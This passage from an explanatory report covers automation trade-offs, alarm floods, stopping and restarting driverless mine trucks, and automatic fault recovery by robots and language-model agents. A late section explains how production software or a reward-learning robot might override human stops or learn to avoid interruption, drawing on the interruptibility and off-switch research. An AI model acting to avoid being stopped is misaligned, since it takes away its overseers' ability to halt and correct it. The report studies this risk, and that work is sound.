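| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages have the predicted signs, but they don't measure the size of the effects. The ranking method counts two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly, and it ranks a small significant difference the same as a large one, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people did 34 percent worse. The result for failures was significant at about 0.03 in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

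Individual experiments also disagreed. In five of the nine, performance after a failure worsened as automation increased. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the degree of automation made almost no difference to performance after a failure (tau = 0.03), and situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation.

The finding that automation does most harm when it chooses the action rests on six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing and choosing. Only two of them measured performance after a failure, with an average tau of about −0.9, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. One of these, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describes earlier results on the degree of automation as somewhat mixed. The finding is a reasonable warning to designers, but two related experiments cannot establish a general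 boundary.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to the meta-analysis mainly because of its participants. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, usually doing laboratory tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only one of the other four, which tested air traffic controllers, reported performance after a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. They accept that the meta-analysis may predict performance in simple work but see little evidence that it does in complex work.

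Jamieson and Skraaning added early results from their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator that reproduces a plant's control room. The experiment compared four levels of automation in carrying out operating procedures. Scored the same way as the meta-analysis, routine performance and workload each had a tau of 0. Situation awareness had a tau of 1, the opposite of the prediction and an effect they call large. The early results included no score for performance after a failure, so they did not yet test the half of the prediction that matters most for takeover.

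Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported the full study in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They set out to test both halves of the trade-off and did not find it.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. They argue that the simulation, the measures and the results were too weak a basis for rejecting the effect in real work. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis.

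Automation involves a trade-off only if it brings some benefit. If more automation did not measurably improve the operators' routine work, they may have relied on it very little, and its failure would then have disrupted their work very little. On this reading, the experiment shows that the automation made no difference to those crews, but not what would happen to people who depended on it. The null result also came from a small group of specialists, so the experiment may have missed a real effect.

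However, the model predicts a routine benefit, so the lack of one is a problem for it. If its supporters exclude every experiment in which experts gain nothing from automation, they will find the trade-off only where conditions already favour it. Wickens and colleagues can fairly say that the nuclear study does not disprove the effect, but they cannot use the student experiments to show that it occurs in a nuclear control room.

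Nuclear operators also work in crews. In simulator results from a slide presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the effect of a handheld device on people's understanding of the process depended on their role in the crew. A single score for the degree of automation would hide such a difference. Like the nuclear operators, a haulage controller has professional experience, but often faces a failure alone with several other tasks waiting, so neither side's results apply directly.

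### Skill loss on the job

The laboratory failures came after hours of automation at most, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with years of it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues list loss of manual skills among the failure modes that automation introduces in mining. They also say that the shortage of controllers makes it hard to release the remaining ones for training. Operators in an overworked control room may therefore have the least chance to maintain their skills.

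For a haulage controller, the skill at risk is mostly judgement. Controllers rarely have to steer a truck, but someone who has driven one may recognise sooner that a short shower will make a particular ramp dangerous. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that limited field experience can also strain a controller's relations with the pit crews, who supply much of the information. As former drivers retire, more of their successors will know the mine only from screens. This may matter, because in research on remote ship monitoring, Saghafian and colleagues report that experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several active alarms.

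The most recent warnings come from office work, where Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They collect evidence of declining critical thinking and of what some researchers call "intuition rust". They distinguish experts who lose skills from beginners who never acquire them because they started with the automation. Experts are also at risk when they work slightly outside their own field, such as an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Programming is a poor guide to how fast a plant operator's skills fade, but the problem of beginners applies to any mine that recruits controllers who have never worked in a pit.

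### Alarm floods

Alarms are meant to help operators notice a failure sooner, but too many sounding at once can slow the next step in their response. Bainbridge accepted that operators of large plants need alarms, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them.

In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. The American standard ISA-18.2 sets the threshold at ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, classifies an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation and more than one a minute as unacceptable. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, it classifies fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive.

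Alarm floods are common because one fault disturbs many measurements. If a cooling pump stops, the flow and pressure behind it fall and several temperatures rise. Each alarm may be sensible on its own, but the operator receives them all together and has to work out that they have one cause. If reading and judging an alarm takes 30 seconds, 100 alarms take 50 minutes, and the operator of the warming reactor had only 30 minutes for the entire takeover.

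A mine can produce the same pattern. If a network outage stops 25 trucks and each one raises an alarm, the controller receives two and a half times the flood threshold from a single fault. One of those trucks may also have stopped for another reason, and its alarm will look much like the rest. Software can group alarms that share a cause, but a wrong grouping may hide the one that needs separate attention.

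The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive investigated. Shortly before 9 am, a lightning strike started a fire and disturbed several units. In one of them, a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up and overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The liquid then broke a corroded pipe, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped. The explosion followed at 1:23 pm and injured 26 people, none seriously.

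In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. This was about 25 times the rate given as manageable after an upset in EEMUA 191, which was published later. The investigators also found that the alarms were poorly prioritised and the displays gave no adequate overview of the process.

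But the upset had lasted more than four hours by then. Comparing the liquid flowing in with the liquid flowing out could have revealed the closed valve much earlier, but no display made that comparison easy. The operators had ample time compared with those in the warming reactor example, and they spent it responding to symptoms. They also kept trying to run the unit when, according to the investigators, they should have shut it down.

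## Stopping and restarting an autonomous machine

A controller of driverless trucks can shut down one that is in trouble by pressing a button, which takes almost no skill. But the truck travels some distance before it stops, and it may stop in a dangerous place. It may also restart unexpectedly. This happened at three or more Australian mines between 2019 and 2023, during or after communications outages.

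### From the button to standstill

Suppose a driverless truck is heading for a stalled light vehicle at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second. The controller has to recognise the danger and press the button. The network then carries the command, the truck's computer accepts it, and the brakes build up force. During this delay, t, the truck continues at its original speed, v. It then slows at a rate a, so that

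stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

The table compares the controller's stop with one that the truck's own sensors trigger, both on a dry, level road. The times and the braking rate are invented.

| Step | Controller presses the button | Truck's sensors detect the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the danger | 5 seconds, 55.6 m | 0.5 seconds, 5.6 m |
| Send the command | 0.5 seconds, 5.6 m | None |
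| Build up brake force | 1 second, 11.1 m | 1 second, 11.1 m |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 4.4 seconds, 24.7 m | 4.4 seconds, 24.7 m |
| Total | About 11 seconds, 97 m | About 6 seconds, 41 m |

The truck covers more than half of the controller's 97 metres before anyone presses the button, so a faster network would make little difference. Even with the automatic stop, the truck will hit the light vehicle at about 27 km/h if the sensors first detect it 30 metres ahead. WorkSafe WA gave response time as one reason why the truck in the 2014 collision could not avoid the water cart.

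Slopes and wet surfaces affect stopping distance more than reaction time does. On a ramp that drops one metre in ten, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of the braking. If a wet surface limits braking to 1.5 m/s², only about 0.5 m/s² remains. The distances below are for the automatic stop.

| Road | Net braking | From 40 km/h | From 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 2.5 m/s² | 41 m | 15 m |
| Dry, downhill | 1.5 m/s² | 58 m | 19 m |
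| Wet, downhill | 0.5 m/s² | 140 m | 39 m |

On the wet ramp, halving the speed shortens the truck's stopping distance by about 100 metres, while eliminating every delay in the automatic stop would shorten it by only 17 metres. If the surface is so slippery that the tyres provide less than 1 m/s² of braking, the brakes cannot stop the truck, and it slides until the ramp levels out or something blocks it.

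Drivers who have seen the trucks brake reliably may not allow for this. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe an incident in which a driverless truck braked for a light vehicle at an intersection. The light vehicle's driver kept going, passed less than ten metres from the truck, and did not report the incident. They suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and note that the same behaviour combined with a loss of traction could plausibly kill someone.

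### When the command cannot arrive

A stop command sent by radio is useless if the radio link has failed. Designers can avoid this problem by having the control system send a regular signal that permits the truck to continue. The truck brakes by itself if the signal is missing for too long. Waiting two seconds before braking adds 22 metres to the stopping distance at 40 km/h, but a much shorter wait would stop trucks for every brief gap in coverage.

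A truck may also have to stop even when its own link is working. If a nearby grader loses its connection, the system can no longer track the grader's exact position, so the trucks around it have to keep clear. An outage can therefore stop several trucks for different reasons, and they may be able to move again at different times.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They are easiest to see in a robot arm.

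| Category | What the control system does | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Brakes clamp the joints, and the arm may swing off its path |
| 1 | Slows the machine under control, then cuts the power | The arm brakes along its path and then loses power |
| 2 | Slows the machine under control and keeps the power on | The motors hold the arm still, ready to continue |

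Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, so it still works when the arm's controller has failed. But the stop is abrupt, and if an electromagnetic gripper also loses power, it will drop its part. Category 1 avoids the jolt, but only if the controller keeps working for another second or so. Category 2 suits a short pause in production. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because after a category 2 stop a single wrong command could set the arm moving again.

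Haul trucks do not fit neatly into these categories. Cutting the power does not stop a moving truck that weighs hundreds of tonnes, so it needs brakes that work without power, such as spring brakes that engage when hydraulic pressure fails. Diesel-electric trucks also slow themselves on long descents by using their wheel motors as generators. A stop that disabled the electric drive during a descent would remove that part of the braking.

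A stopped truck may still be in danger or endanger others. In September 2025, the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly incident report* (2025) listed an empty autonomous truck that veered off course on a wet road and stopped in the opposite lane. Six weeks later, the early November issue (Government of British Columbia, 2025) listed two more. One spun roughly 100 degrees at about 45 km/h and stopped in the oncoming lane. The other spun about 110 degrees at only 21 km/h but stayed in its own lane. These brief entries do not mention whether a stop command played any part. A truck stopped in the oncoming lane is safe only if approaching trucks also stop, so the control system has to halt nearby trucks when one spins.

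In a chemical plant, a button that cut power to everything would stop the cooling too. A reactor shut down at 110°C could then reach 150°C if it still held enough unreacted material to heat its contents by another 40°C. Stopping the stirrer can also be dangerous, because the ingredients may separate and stop reacting, then mix and react all at once when someone restarts it. Engineers therefore choose a safe state for each part of the plant. If the power fails, the feed valve might close, the cooling valve might open, and the stirrer might run on a backup supply.

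### Latching and reset

A *latched* stop remains in force after its cause has gone, until somebody deliberately resets it. An emergency-stop button latches mechanically, staying in when pushed until someone twists or pulls it to release it. Releasing the button must not start the machine. It only allows a separate command to start it. Otherwise, a technician who released the button to check whether it was stuck could set a robot moving.

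The person who resets a stop should be able to check that nobody is in danger. The reset button for a robot cell is therefore usually outside the fence, where the operator can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach the button. If a machine is too large to see all of it, each person who enters can lock the power switch off with a personal padlock. Nobody can then restore power until everyone has come out and removed their padlock.

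A haulage controller in a distant city can see vehicles that broadcast their positions, but not a person who has climbed out of one. If resetting a stopped truck is to be safe for people on foot, someone at the site has to confirm where they are, or those people need their own way to keep the truck stopped.

Resets also lose their value when they become routine. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate counted 42 unplanned withdrawals of workers from parts of underground mines in one month (*Incident periodical*, 2023). Power loss caused 38 of them, and half of those involved auxiliary fans. The inspectorate complained that mines often accepted repeated resets of tripped power supplies or fans over days and weeks without investigating the cause. It asked how many trips a mine would tolerate before investigating.

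Latching every stop would be impractical, however. If 25 trucks each stop four times an hour for another vehicle, and each reset takes the controller 30 seconds, resets would take up 50 minutes of every hour. The controller would probably begin approving them without looking. A truck that pauses for a passing grader can reasonably move off by itself once the grader has gone. Using the same automatic release after a longer stop is risky because people have had time to leave their vehicles or approach the truck.

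### Suspended, or only waiting

A stationary truck with its brakes on may be *suspended*, meaning someone has taken it out of autonomous operation and it will stay put until someone deliberately returns it to service. It may instead be waiting for a condition to clear, after which it can drive off without further instruction. At the Western Australian mine where two trucks moved as workers went to board them, this waiting state was called *exception mode*. A truck in exception mode applies all its brakes, according to an incident summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote. It can therefore look the same as a suspended truck, except for the lights that show its mode.

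The incident happened on 29 December 2019. When the communications trailer failed, the two trucks stopped to keep clear of the protective boundaries around nearby vehicles that had lost communication. Both trucks were still connected, but staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume autonomous operation.

While two operators walked towards the trucks, their colleagues switched off the disconnected vehicles, as instructed. Deactivating the last one removed the boundary that had kept the trucks stopped. Both trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward. One operator got into the cab of one truck, braked and switched it to manual mode. The other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

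If the trucks had truly been disconnected, each step would have made sense and switching off the other vehicles would have been harmless. But the system treated a vehicle that someone had switched off much like one that had driven away, and allowed the trucks to proceed. WorkSafe WA lists the ability of staff to override critical safety functions as a contributory cause. It adds that the operators did not look at the mode lights, and that earlier communications problems may have made them less alert to the danger.

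Better attention to the lights might have prevented this incident, but it would not be a sufficient safeguard, because someone else can change the truck's mode after an operator has read the lights correctly and begun climbing. It would be safer for the person boarding to suspend the truck first in a way that nobody else can undo, just as a technician padlocks a power switch. WorkSafe WA required mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also told mines to consider driving stranded trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody would have to board them.

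A similar weakness appeared in the loading areas that Pascoe and colleagues studied. Staff in light vehicles had to lock an area electronically to keep driverless trucks out. When they forgot, or did not press the button properly, the trucks drove in. The system treated any unlocked area as open to trucks, although it could equally have been left unlocked by mistake.

### Restarting after an outage

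On the night of 11 February 2019, a driverless truck reversed slowly into a parked one at Christmas Creek, Fortescue's iron ore mine in Western Australia. Fortescue confirmed this, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. A press account quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues adds that the truck had stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection. When coverage returned, its lidar detected the truck behind and it stayed where it was, but it then reversed for reasons the account does not explain.

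Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous haulage system had failed. She pointed out that its driverless trucks had travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, according to *Not so autonomous*, a trade-press article that also reported the suspected wi-fi dropout. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues nevertheless think some kind of communication failure occurred between the truck and the control room. They add that the consequences could have been serious if the object behind the truck had been an occupied light vehicle.

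The kilometres driven are weak evidence about this hazard, which arises when a truck restarts after an outage. The number of such restarts would be more relevant. Suppose a mine's network works 99.9 percent of the time and each outage lasts five minutes. The mine would then have about 105 outages a year. If each outage stops 25 trucks, there would be about 2,600 restarts a year, and an error that occurs in one restart out of 10,000 would happen roughly once every four years. A fleet could therefore cover a vast distance without providing much evidence about such a rare error.

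In August 2023, a driverless truck restarted at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland and endangered an excavator driver who was on foot. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, names the mine, and the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate describes the incident. When communications failed, the excavator driver lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The truck was already in position for loading. Communications returned while the driver was on the way back to the cab, and the truck began reversing towards the excavator. The driver had no time to move the boom, and the truck damaged one of the boom's hydraulic cylinders. The driver was not hurt.

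The chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the incident a failure of safety systems. Both statements can be true, because a truck that follows a badly chosen restart rule is working as designed. Hill also argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. Applied literally, this would halt haulage whenever someone inspected a road nearby, but it would be much less disruptive as a condition for restarting after an outage.

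The inspectorate asked mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks start and whether staff first make radio contact with every operator on the circuit. An alarm is the weaker measure because it helps only those who hear it, understand it and have time to get clear. At the Western Australian mine, the horn gave two people just enough time to do so. Radio contact can confirm that everyone is ready before anything moves. If ten drivers each need 20 seconds to answer, the call takes a little over three minutes, or about six hours a year for 105 outages. That is a substantial delay for a large fleet, but less than the nearly nine hours the outages themselves last.

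A mine could therefore latch only the stops that follow a network outage or last longer than, say, two minutes. The controller would reset the trucks only after the radio call. The inspectorate also asked whether mines had considered equipment that detects when an excavator driver is out of the seat. This would detect a driver who leaves the cab after answering the call, but not someone standing elsewhere in the pit.

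Manual restarts need their own safety check. In October 2018 a worker went to recover a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp, where the mine had made a single lane for other trucks to pass. The restarted truck began broadcasting its position only after a delay. The worker, who had no indication of this and could not see a driverless truck approaching from behind, drove into its path, and it could not stop in time. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, every component had worked as intended. An interlock that kept the parking brake on until the truck was broadcasting its position could have prevented the collision, even if the worker did not know about the delay.

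### The fall at Centinela

At about 7:15 am on 12 November 2026, a driverless Caterpillar truck left the road and fell down a drop at Centinela, Antofagasta Minerals' mine in northern Chile. The Chilean mining regulator, Sernageomin, confirmed the accident, which injured nobody. Diario El Zonda (2026), an Argentine newspaper, reported that the truck had lost communication with its control system beforehand. At the time of that report, investigators had not established a causal link between the lost communication and the accident. *Camión autónomo se desbarranca en Minera Centinela tras perder comunicación durante operación* (Bejarano, 2026) reports that the company closed off the area and began an assessment there.

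Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* said the truck left its path because the remote operator could no longer steer it or apply the emergency brakes, but later acknowledged that nobody had established a causal relationship. The explanation also fits poorly with how driverless haulage normally works, since the truck steers and brakes itself and should stop when it loses communication.

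At least three explanations would fit the reported sequence. The truck may have failed to stop automatically. It may have braked correctly but slid over the edge, which is more likely on a slope or close to a drop. Or a single fault on board, such as a loss of electrical power, may have disabled both the radio and the controls. A second communications network would help only if the lost connection was the cause. If a recording of the truck's speed, brake pressure and position in the last seconds survived the fall, it could show which of these happened.

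## Machines that detect and repair their own faults

In *automatic recovery*, a machine detects a fault, chooses a remedy and resumes work without a person. A very simple example is a driverless truck that stops when the network fails and drives on when it returns. Engineers have long programmed such responses one fault at a time. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested language models and learned control programs that also choose remedies for faults nobody had listed in advance. Automatic recovery saves people tedious and sometimes dangerous work, but it also removes many of a supervisor's chances to learn that something was wrong.

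### One jam, from detection to confirmation

If a metal blank catches on the edge of its rack as the robot arm in an unattended cell lifts it, recovery takes six steps.

| Step | What the cell does |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Samples the force on the arm and the width of the gripper many times a second |
| Detect | Registers high force while the arm is not moving |
| Diagnose | Attributes the force to a caught blank |
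| Choose a remedy | Selects "back off 20 mm, tilt, lift again" |
| Act | Carries out the movement |
| Confirm | Checks by camera that the gripper holds the blank and nothing else has moved |

Diagnosis is the step designers most often skip. A dropped tool in the arm's path or a failing force sensor would produce the same reading as a caught blank, and lifting again wouldn't fix either problem. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, describe the same problem in chemical plants, where one symptom can have several causes that each need a different response.

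Confirmation matters because an alarm can clear while the fault remains. If the arm drops the blank into the machine tool, the force returns to normal, but the next cut may break the tool. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the planning program record what should be true after each movement before the movement begins. If the observed scene differs, the difference helps show what went wrong, and the robot does not simply repeat the movement.

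### Routines, fault-tolerant control and planned recovery

A *fixed recovery routine* is a sequence that an engineer has written for a named fault, such as "back off, try three times, then halt and send a message". It runs almost instantly, and engineers can test it thoroughly because it does the same thing every time. But it only covers faults that somebody has foreseen. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) notes that one rule-based method requires people to model every motion and task rule by hand.

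*Fault-tolerant control* keeps a process running with a damaged part by adjusting the rest. Suppose a cooling pump normally runs at 60 percent of full speed. When wear cuts the flow it delivers at any given speed by a fifth, the controller estimates the loss and restores the flow by raising the speed to 75 percent. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, say such methods give certified, predictable responses to the faults that engineers anticipated. They see a use for language models where nobody has prepared a response.

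In their design, the language model receives the fault, the current readings and a description of the plant, and suggests an action such as a new set point. A separate validator accepts or rejects the suggestion. If it rejects the suggestion, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional safety routine takes over. A simple validator checks whether the named valve exists and whether the plant's rules permit the next state. A more computationally demanding one simulates the result. For the reactor with the partly blocked cooling line, a lower temperature setting would pass the simple check, but a simulation would show that the cooling system cannot reach that temperature and that reducing the feed might work better. Gill and colleagues applied this approach to a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing plant and report that the model found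 effective remedies after a few rejected attempts.

A robot may also use a *learned recovery policy*, a program trained on examples of successful corrections to turn camera images into movements. Such a policy suits jams and dropped parts, which are hard to describe in rules.

Language models are still slow for many faults. Half a minute is an acceptable delay for a jammed robot cell but may be too long for a reactor. *Goal-oriented Communication* cites 15.38 seconds for GPT-4 to produce a plan and 2.87 seconds for a much smaller model. A truck at 40 km/h travels 171 metres in the time GPT-4 takes. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used language models to control two small heaters. A decision took 34 seconds on average on the physical equipment, against 12 in a simulation that paused while the model worked. Because the real heaters kept running, the readings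 behind each proposal went out of date and the model needed more attempts.

### How often planned recovery works

The most impressive score comes from the most abstract task. Vyas and Mercangöz represented a plant as a diagram of operating states and the permitted transitions between them, then asked language models to find a route from a faulty state back to normal operation. They generated 20 random diagrams at each of ten sizes. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five retries. A small LLaMA model succeeded on only 30 percent of the largest diagrams, often repeating routes that the validator had already rejected. However, an ordinary search algorithm solves such a diagram almost instantly, and the hard part in a real plant is knowing which transitions a new fault has blocked.

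In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on physical two-armed robots that packed a pencil box, stacked rings and handled mahjong tiles. Before the trials, a language-model agent developed 25 recovery skills, such as freeing a jammed pencil, in a simulated copy of the workstation. On the real robots, a vision-language model monitored the camera images, decided when to intervene, selected a skill and checked the result. If no skill applied or the attempt failed, a person demonstrated the correction. After two consecutive interventions, a person demonstrated the whole task.

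Further training raised the robots' average success rate from 23.8 to 77.5 percent, and the recovery skills raised it to 87.5 percent. Each figure comes from 80 trials, so the recovery skills added eight successes, which could plausibly be due to chance. On one task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. That is a real improvement, but with only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be about one in three.

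Tang and colleagues report a larger effect in a cell that imitates an assembly line. They made parts slip, put obstacles in the way and moved the target, and say that their system raised the recovery rate from below 5 percent to 95 percent. They induced failures in 20 trials, so 95 percent would mean 19 recoveries from the three types of failure they had chosen.

Results are much worse when robots have to deal with the failures they cause. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 situations in which robot-control models had gone wrong in simulation, grouped them into four levels of difficulty, and tested whether six models could still finish the job.

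| What the robot has to do | Range of success across models and task groups |
|---|---|
| Repeat the failed action | 7 to 57% |
| Adapt the action to a small change | 4 to 42% |
| Restore an object it has displaced | 4 to 35% |
| Remove an obstruction it has created elsewhere | 0 to 12% |

Models that could not recover tended to repeat the failed action, often with worse consequences each time. They also did worse when they made more movements between observations.

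*JARVIS* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results in robotic assembly. Across 25 disturbed tasks, the average score rose only from 54.73 to 55.14. Scores improved on eight tasks, one by 26 points, but the score on another task fell by 16. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), AI agents that controlled robots directly recovered from 57.7 percent of failed actions by the end of the episode. That figure includes recoveries in episodes that later failed.

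These results are compatible. The *Recova* robots had rehearsed corrections for particular tasks at particular workstations, with a person available when the corrections failed, while the six models in *LIBERO-RECOVER* had no separate recovery system. A factory that uses its own logs to automate recovery from its common jams can therefore expect much better results than one that relies on a general model to handle any fault. Neither factory can assume that a high success rate on familiar jams will carry over to new ones.

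### What the operator no longer sees

*Masking* is automatic compensation that hides a growing fault from supervisors. Suppose a robot cell clears 95 percent of its jams automatically and sends an alarm only when it can't clear one. A forklift then hits the rack and bends it slightly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jams | 1 a day | 20 a day |
| Jams cleared automatically | 19 in 20 days | 19 a day |
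| Alarms | 1 in 20 days | 1 a day |

The alarms have also increased twentyfold, but only from one in 20 days to one a day. One alarm a day is unlikely to worry anyone, especially if different technicians answer it. Better recovery would hide the damage more completely. If the cell began clearing 99.75 percent of its jams while the rack was getting worse, the operator would still receive only one alarm in 20 days.

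Masking becomes dangerous when the capacity to compensate runs out. David Woods and Matthieu Branlat call this pattern *decompensation* in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011). In the first phase, automatic responses counteract a growing disturbance, and the system appears nearly normal. In the second, those responses reach their limit and the system deteriorates quickly, so its supervisors have little time to understand a problem that has been developing for much longer.

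The worn cooling pump shows both phases. It delivers the required flow until wear has reduced its output by 40 percent, when the controller is already running it at full speed. If the loss grows to 50 percent, the flow drops to 83 percent of what the process needs. An operator who watches only the flow sees no change until the loss passes 40 percent, but one who watches the pump's speed can see it climb from 60 to 100 percent before then. The robot cell has a limit too. If clearing a jam takes four minutes and the schedule leaves two hours to spare each day, 20 jams take 80 minutes and delay no deliveries, but output falls if there are more than 30 jams a day.

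On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, lost thrust in its right outboard engine at 41,000 feet. The left engines then turned the nose to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, which would have been the proper correction, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. The captain was concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed. By the time he disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose, the autopilot had little or no control left in reserve. The aircraft rolled to the right and dived into cloud, and the crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

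The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that overreliance on the autopilot contributed. It also concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Both findings are reasonable. The turning wheel in front of the captain gave him some evidence of how hard the autopilot was working, but he was busy and the aircraft was still flying level.

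Woods and Branlat conclude that supervisors need to see how hard the automation is working and how much capacity it has left, as well as the result. Flight 006 suggests that a display alone may not be enough. An alert when the pump passes 80 percent of full speed, or when jams use half of the spare time, would reach an operator who is busy with something else.

### When a human stop looks like a fault

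Suppose production software restarts any cell that has been idle for ten minutes without a recorded fault. A technician at home sees something odd on the camera and stops the cell to examine it. Nobody intended the software to override a person, but it restarts the cell ten minutes later because its records do not distinguish a deliberate stop from a stall.

Research on recovery can encourage this confusion. Tang and colleagues include unexpected obstacles, which they label "safety stops", among the disturbances a robot should recover from, for instance by clearing the obstacle, instead of "blindly halting". This is sensible if the obstacle is a box, but the robot should halt if it is a technician's arm. Their trials do not show a robot overriding a person, but a system that learns to minimise downtime needs some way to distinguish people from objects.

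A program that learns from rewards might also learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, staff switch off the robot if it is outside and bring it in. The robot may then learn to stay inside even in dry weather, which its owners never intended.

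Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. Suppose that a trip outside is worth 10, sorting is worth 6, and staff interrupt half of the trips, which then earn nothing. An algorithm called Sarsa estimates the value of an action from what the robot actually does next, including what people force it to do:

reward now + γ × value of the next action taken

Here γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Ignoring that reduction, the estimate for a trip settles at 5, so the robot stays inside. Another algorithm, Q-learning, uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take it:

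reward now + γ × value of the best next action

Its estimate stays at 10, and the robot keeps going outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, because in the long run it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but they give a modified version that does.

The proof assumes that an interruption takes effect whatever the program would have chosen. It also assumes that the program keeps exploring indefinitely, so people cannot interrupt it every time, although they may do so increasingly often. The result applies in the limit of endless learning and does not guarantee anything about the first month. It removes only a bias that interruptions would cause, and does not show that the robot is safe when it stops or that someone will press the button in time.

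*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, asks when a robot would benefit from leaving its off switch alone. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants, but is uncertain whether the action is worth a gain or a loss, U. Switching off is worth zero. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, good actions go ahead and bad ones do not, so the value of waiting is

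E[max(U, 0)]

where E denotes the average over the robot's uncertainty. This can never be less than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is greater when the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

For example, a cell might estimate a 60 percent chance that a remedy gains $10 and a 40 percent chance that it loses $10. Acting immediately is worth $2 on average, and waiting for a person who always judges the remedy correctly is worth $6. If the person is wrong in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e dollars, which is better than acting if e is below 40 percent. But if the cell estimates a 95 percent chance that the remedy gains $10, acting is worth $9, and waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

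The robot's deference therefore depends on its uncertainty and on the person's competence. A system that is wrongly certain of its diagnosis gains nothing by waiting, although that is when a stop would be most useful. The basic game also assumes that waiting has no downside and that the person responds. Neither assumption holds when the technician is asleep.

Few industrial systems fit either Orseau and Armstrong's model or the off-switch game. A fixed routine doesn't learn or estimate what people want, so it obeys or cancels a stop as programmed. The language-model planners described by Vyas and colleagues do not learn from rewards as they run. The robots in *Recova* learn from successful attempts and human demonstrations but not from failed attempts, so a takeover does not act as a penalty. Orseau and Armstrong's result would apply most directly to a cell that keeps learning from production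 rewards while people interrupt it. The off-switch game comes closest to describing a planner that weighs the value of a repair and can ask an operator for approval. For most machines, what happens after a stop depends on wiring and software permissions.

### Five limits, tried on the jam

**Retry limits.** Suppose 96 percent of jams involve a loose blank, which each attempt has an 80 percent chance of freeing, and the other 4 percent involve a wedged blank that never comes free. Three attempts clear about 95 percent of all jams. If the blank is still stuck after that, the chance that it is wedged has risen from 4 to 84 percent. Three attempts is therefore a sensible limit, because a fourth would have only a 13 percent chance of success and every pull on a wedged blank may bend the rack further.

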